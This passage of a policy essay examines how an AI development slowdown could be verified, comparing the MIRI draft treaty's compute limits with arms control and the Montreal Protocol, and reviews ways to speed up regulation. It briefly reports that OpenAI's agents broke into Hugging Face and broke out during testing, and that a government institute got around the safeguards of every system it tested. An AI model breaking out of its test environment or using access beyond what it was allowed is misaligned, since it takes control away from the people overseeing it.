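A real slowdown would take much more than a hotline, because each side would want proof that the other had slowed down. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can check on each other. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country.

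AI is harder to inspect than missiles because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, and they look the same either way. A pause in training is also easier to reverse than the destruction of a missile, since the lab can start again with the same chips. Even limits on missiles led to disputes. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and withdrew from it in 2019.

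The most detailed published proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
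- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
- Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory.
- Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how people were using them.
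- Members would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the other rules harder to enforce.

Large training runs are easier for inspectors to detect than small ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 13,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide because they would cost roughly $400 million and use about 20 megawatts of power. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time would need only about 130 chips, which would cost $4 million and fit in one room. Eight clusters of 16 chips, each small enough to escape monitoring, would together have almost enough chips for the smaller run if engineers could link them.

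Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model would need, and because better algorithms get more out of the same amount. Their limit is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. But a lower limit also makes cheating cheaper and easier to hide. Research is even harder to police, since developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips.

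Some of the technical problems look easier. thezvi cites research from MIRI showing that others can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if its developer reports enough detail. An inspector could then repeat a sample of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. This would expose a false report from a known data centre but would not find a secret data centre.

Labs would also have to reveal information they now protect. Anthropic, which redacted key evidence from METR's report, would presumably be even more reluctant to show its data to inspectors from China.

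Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not exist. But they think the alternatives are worse. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

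### One treaty that worked and one plan that failed

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before, with very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, was never adopted.

| | Montreal Protocol | Baruch Plan | Slowing frontier AI |
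|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | About two dozen countries at first, now all of them | Two that mattered | Two governments and a few labs at first, more later |
| Substitutes | Chemical companies could sell replacements | Nothing could replace the bomb | Existing models would remain in use |
| Verifiability | Few producers, and scientists could measure the gases in the air | Inspectors would have needed access to the whole Soviet Union | Large data centres are hard to hide, but small runs and research are not |

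Bernard Baruch's plan failed even though it mainly needed the consent of one country, the Soviet Union, so the number of parties does not explain the difference. He proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines, and punish violators, with no country able to veto the penalty. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Accepting Baruch's order would have meant opening Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission approved the plan in December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

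Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol a great deal. DuPont, the largest producer of the harmful chemicals, came to support limits as it prepared to sell alternatives. Compliance was also easier to check than for atomic weapons, because scientists could detect violations by measuring the air, without permission to enter a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

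AI falls between these cases. A pause in training would leave people free to use current models, and most firms are far from using everything those models can do. The economy might therefore lose less from a pause than the labs would. But the labs' investors are paying for future models, and Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. There is also no equivalent of measuring the air that would detect a secret training run.

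The Baruch Plan also shows that the order of concessions matters. A pause today might leave American labs ahead, so China would have to open its data centres while it was still behind. The United States would fear that China would use the pause to catch up in secret. The two countries could reduce both concerns by starting with measures that require similar concessions from each side, such as declaring their largest data centres on the same day.

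### Unable to stop, or unwilling?

The events of 2026 could mean that the competitors are trapped in a race they would like to leave, or that they want to race. Competitors that felt trapped would at least take steps that require little effort and make it easier to stop later.

Leaders of the AI labs asked for inspections that would apply to their own companies, and Anthropic let METR see internal data. But none of the labs has a binding promise to slow down, since Anthropic withdrew the one it had made. The labs are behaving like companies that would stop if everyone else did but will not give up much to make that happen.

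The US government looks more like a willing competitor. If America leads by a year or more, as Trump says, it could slow down for several months and stay ahead, so fear of China can't fully explain his refusal to do so. If the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the fear is more reasonable, but so is negotiating while America still has a lead to bargain with. Trump may be less opposed to limits than he sounds in public, given his reported remark after meeting Xi.

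China's position is harder to judge. It calls for cooperation on safety, but it gives up little by doing so, because it is behind the United States and would gain if the leader slowed down. It has not had to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into its data centres in exchange for an American pause, because the United States has not publicly offered one.

A specific offer, with limits, dates and inspectors, would reveal more about both governments than another speech. The other side would have to be able to accept it without first giving up its own security. Historians still disagree about whether the Baruch Plan met that condition, and whether some of its American supporters expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

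## Can institutions be made faster?

Governments could try to speed institutions up instead of slowing AI down. Gary Marchant, who gave the best-known account of the pacing problem, argued for this in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*. He warned that a statute meant to last 20 years could be obsolete in six months if nobody yet understands the technology. He wanted "adaptive" governance, in which officials can revise rules and agencies quickly as evidence comes in.

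To respond to a new technology, an institution has to learn what is happening, decide what to do and enforce its decision. A reform helps most when it speeds up the slowest of these steps, because the steps it leaves unchanged limit the gain, just as the remaining tasks do when AI does only part of a job.

### Principles instead of technical detail

Lawmakers can avoid having to revise some laws by making them technology-neutral, for example by setting a required stopping distance for cars. Principles-based regulation goes further, because an authority sets only a broad duty and companies work out how to meet it. Margan warns in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that companies may reach a required result without fixing the underlying problem, and that principles depend on trust between companies and regulators.

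Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, relied heavily on principles, including a duty to treat customers fairly. This duty proved useful after banks sold millions of people loan insurance that many did not need or could not claim on. The banks argued that they had followed the detailed sales rules. In 2011 the High Court ruled that the regulator could hold them to the principle as well, and they eventually paid customers more than £38 billion. But many customers waited years for their money. The regulator's chief executive also conceded in 2009 that principles do not work on people who have no principles, and the regulator admitted that it had supervised Northern Rock badly before the bank failed in 2007.

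Laws that set out broad principles do not need to be rewritten whenever technology changes, but they leave more for regulators and courts to decide. A duty to use AI fairly in hiring, for example, would still apply to new models, but a regulator or court would have to judge what was fair.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to reexamine the law or agency, and is easier to ignore.

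Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other American states had followed by 1981. By 1990 about a third of them had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress may have thought the powers worked, so renewal alone doesn't prove that the sunset clause failed.

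A sunset clause means legislators have to reconsider a law, but it does not help them agree on what to do. If they can't agree, the law expires, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did for new applicants, and that can hurt the people it protects. Sunset clauses are therefore safer for technical thresholds than for benefits that people rely on.

### Triggers and automatic stabilisers

Legislators can also decide in advance, by writing a law whose effects change when a set condition is met. Economists call some programmes of this kind automatic stabilisers, because they support the economy in a downturn without a new vote. Spending on unemployment insurance, the best-known example, rises as soon as more people claim it. Since 1970 the United States has also had an extended programme, which adds 13 weeks of benefits when unemployment in a state is high and rising. Its basic trigger requires that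 at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and that this share is at least 20% higher than at the same time in the previous two years.

Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani (2016) measured how well unemployment insurance stabilises local economies by comparing American counties with more and less generous benefits. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in generosity reduced the effect of a bad local shock on employment growth by 7% and on earnings growth by 6%. The gain is modest, but it doesn't depend on anyone in Washington noticing that a town's factory has closed.

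A badly chosen trigger can switch help off too early or on by mistake. Because the extended programme compares unemployment with previous years, benefits can stop while unemployment is still high but no longer rising. In December 2010 Congress had to let states compare over a longer period. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The rate reached that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed.

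Sahm's trigger would probably miss the harm that AI appears to have done so far. The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs equals about 1% of all jobs in the American payroll sample, and it built up over more than three and a half years. Even if every missing worker counted as unemployed, the shortfall would have raised the unemployment rate by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. A better trigger might follow young people's employment over several years. The payments it triggered would also have to reach people who had never earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance.

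Governments can use AI capabilities as triggers too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, and the European Commission can change that threshold without reopening the law. Triggers like this speed up decisions only if officials can measure the right thing. AI capabilities are harder to measure than unemployment, which statisticians have tracked for decades. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed its danger thresholds.

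### Learning sooner

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a limited number of real customers while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first one for financial companies, and more than 50 countries have introduced their own. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox and became 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

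The regulator might have picked companies that would have done well anyway. The researchers checked this by comparing early entrants with later ones, and entrants with similar companies that never took part. The results were similar. They think the sandbox gave investors better information and reduced the cost and uncertainty of regulation. These figures measure what companies gained, not whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules. A small trial also can't show what happens to entry-level jobs when thousands of employers adopt the same tool.

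Government testing institutes study AI models directly. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Such findings are useful, but the institute depends on companies' cooperation. Other institutions learn little from American tests because the government has withheld information about its testing framework even from Congress, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI*.

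More staff can speed up this kind of work. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But the reviewers also got deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the FDA disputed their data.

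Faster statistics could help governments see sooner how AI is affecting jobs. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab tracks AI's economic effects using payroll records, so in August 2026 it could report on employment up to June. The official census of American jobs is far more complete but takes about five months. Faster figures still don't show whether AI caused a change, and early estimates can be wrong. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by 258,000, and President Trump dismissed its head the same day. Statisticians who fear being punished for corrections have a reason to publish later.

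Legislators also need to learn about AI. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that US Senate staff can use three basic chatbots but not the AI agents at the centre of the debate. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, calls the security argument for this restriction a pretext, since large companies use agents with sensitive data. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the Senate has some reason for caution. It could let staff try agents on computers that hold no confidential files.

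### Coordinators and private regulators

In 2015 Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed "governance coordinating committees". Each committee would follow one technology, bring together the agencies, companies and campaign groups involved, and point out gaps and overlaps in their work. It could not make rules. No government appears to have given an AI committee quite this role, so there are no results to judge. A committee could help officials learn and divide the work, but agencies could ignore it, and companies with more staff than the campaign groups might dominate it.

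*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the results they want from AI and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results. Competition might produce new tests faster than a single agency could, but it might also reward the regulators that scrutinise companies least.

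An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious that danger is. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Private enforcement can work if the companies under inspection do not control the inspectors' income. In a regulatory market, companies would control some of that income because they would choose which regulator to hire.

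### Letting AI write the rules

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, ProPublica reported in January 2026. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law.

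It is hard to find out what came of the plan. A member of staff told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Outsiders have little chance of identifying other rules drafted with AI. Bridget Dooling writes, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that AI-written text can go undetected. People who want to challenge such a rule in court may not know that they have a case.

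In 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk promoted, pitched a more ambitious tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each housing regulation. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that deletion was the default and that staff who disagreed had to explain why. According to slides from HUD (2026), once lawyers have chosen which arguments from the public to use, the final rule will arrive by email "within a few minutes". FedScoop could not establish whether any HUD rule had relied on the tool.

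The evidence is better for using AI to read public comments. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes how a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry by theme. This took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison overstates the tool's advantage because the tool could match either group. On a fairer measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

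Consult therefore seems to sort comments about as well as people do. But the experts' 22 hours of checking averages only about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have reread most of them. In an earlier Scottish trial, the median review took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. Sorting comments by theme is also a different task from spotting the one objection that shows a rule is unsafe. The British team partly addressed this by reading stakeholders' responses in full.

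Jordan Ascher, a lawyer who studies regulation, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can check its work. If checking an answer takes staff as long as producing it themselves, AI saves no time. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits all of them. The Transportation Department may struggle to meet this standard, since it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

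Even if AI drafted rules perfectly, it would save less time than its promoters suggest. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, recounts that DOGE promised to save 93% of the hours people spend on the work. But cutting working hours doesn't shorten the wait for a rule by the same proportion. The Environmental Protection Agency took about five and a half years, on average, to complete a rule on toxic air pollution. If a quarter of that time went on drafting and reading comments, and AI made both ten times as fast, the rule would still take about four years and three months.

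Part of the remaining time goes to conflict. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) argues that the biggest obstacle agencies face is political and corporate opposition to finishing rules. She writes for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. AI can also amplify that opposition to rules. Skerry describes how a Southern California air authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The comments may not have decided the vote, but officials had to deal with them.

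Reading comments faster does not make officials act on them either. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), which campaigns against housing discrimination, calculated that 93% to 96% of substantive comments opposed changes to a federal rule on fair lending. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted the rule largely as proposed. The bureau did not have to follow the majority. But it did not lack information about what people thought, so using AI to provide that information faster may not make governments more responsive.

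AI can help outsiders check an agency's work too. The National Fair Housing Alliance, for example, used four AI models to sort comments on a proposed HUD rule. HUD had received 1,109 comments, but the group could analyse only the 592 that the department had published by then, a limit that more powerful models would not have removed.

### Rules that run at machine speed

Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, want computers to enforce ethical limits as fast as companies release AI models. Their system has four gates:

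1. Before training, an oversight board approves a statement of the model's purpose and limits, in a form that software can read.
2. During training, developers link every safety measure to a recorded reason.
3. Testers then attack the model, and no more than 5% of attacks may succeed.
4. Software combines the results into an index, on which a model needs at least 80 points. Any critical breach sets the index to zero.

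A model that passes gets a digital certificate, and servers won't run a model without one. The zero rule is sensible because it stops a company from using good marks elsewhere to offset a dangerous fault. The other thresholds are less convincing. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The system also checks risk forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and the system accepts anything up to 0.25, which a forecaster can get by answering "50%" to every question.

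There are also reasons for caution about the evidence behind the proposal. Amin and colleagues say it rests on a systematic review of 130 studies. They write that their search found 4,286 records, but their table of the same searches adds up to 589. They also cite the Hugging Face incident as a reason for such controls, but requiring a certificate before release would not have stopped those agents, because they broke out during testing.

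Stock exchanges show that automatic rules can work in a narrower setting. American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it seemed to make investors rush to sell before trading stopped. Exchanges can measure a fall in prices exactly, but there is no equally clear measure of whether an AI model treats people justly. People would have to make that judgement first, which takes time, before a machine could enforce it quickly.

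### What slowness protects

Some delays give people time to object, and American agencies must also justify their rules with reasons a court can review. In 1981 the Transportation Department repealed a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the department had not properly explained its decision and had not even considered requiring airbags alone. The department issued a new requirement in 1984. Former officials warn in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that courts may similarly overturn AI-drafted rules.

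Delay can also prevent a disaster. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law at the time, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence for over a year, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. OpenAI's proposal for testing AI models would similarly let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline.

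Kelsey's delay was useful because she spent it looking for evidence. Waiting does much less good when nobody is learning anything, as when injured American workers waited for compensation laws that other countries already had. Slow procedures give a small charity time to prepare its objections, but they can also protect the powerful, since a large company can use the time to lobby and sue. Someone defending a delay should therefore be able to say what people are doing with the time and who is harmed by the wait.

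Agencies can adopt minor, uncontroversial rules faster. Margan describes "direct final rulemaking", in which an agency publishes such a rule and it takes effect automatically unless somebody objects. Other rules still go through the full procedure.

### Where the delay is

Different institutions get stuck at different steps:

| Delay | Slowest step | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for American industrial accidents | Deciding | More political power for workers |
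| EU rules on hiring software | Deciding, then preparing to enforce | Technical standards written alongside the law |
| Help for workers after the China shock | Deciding | Payments triggered by local job losses |
| Penalties for AI-written essays | Enforcing | Supervised exams |
| Help for young people shut out of office jobs | Learning, then deciding | Faster data and benefits that do not depend on past earnings |

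Deciding is the most common bottleneck and the step that new technology helps least. US courts, for example, have had trouble agreeing on their own rules for AI. In *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, Overley (2026) reports that officials were close to shelving a prominent AI project after disputes about the burden on lawyers and even about how to define AI. Drafting the rules faster would not have settled either dispute.

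Triggers may help most here, because people who expect different futures can agree on the same trigger. A legislator who thinks AI will create plenty of jobs can vote for a benefit that begins only if those jobs don't appear, since she expects it to cost nothing. One who fears mass unemployment can vote for it because she expects people to need it. But this works only for disagreements about what will happen, and legislators who disagree about whether the state should support people who lose work to AI will have the same argument about the trigger.
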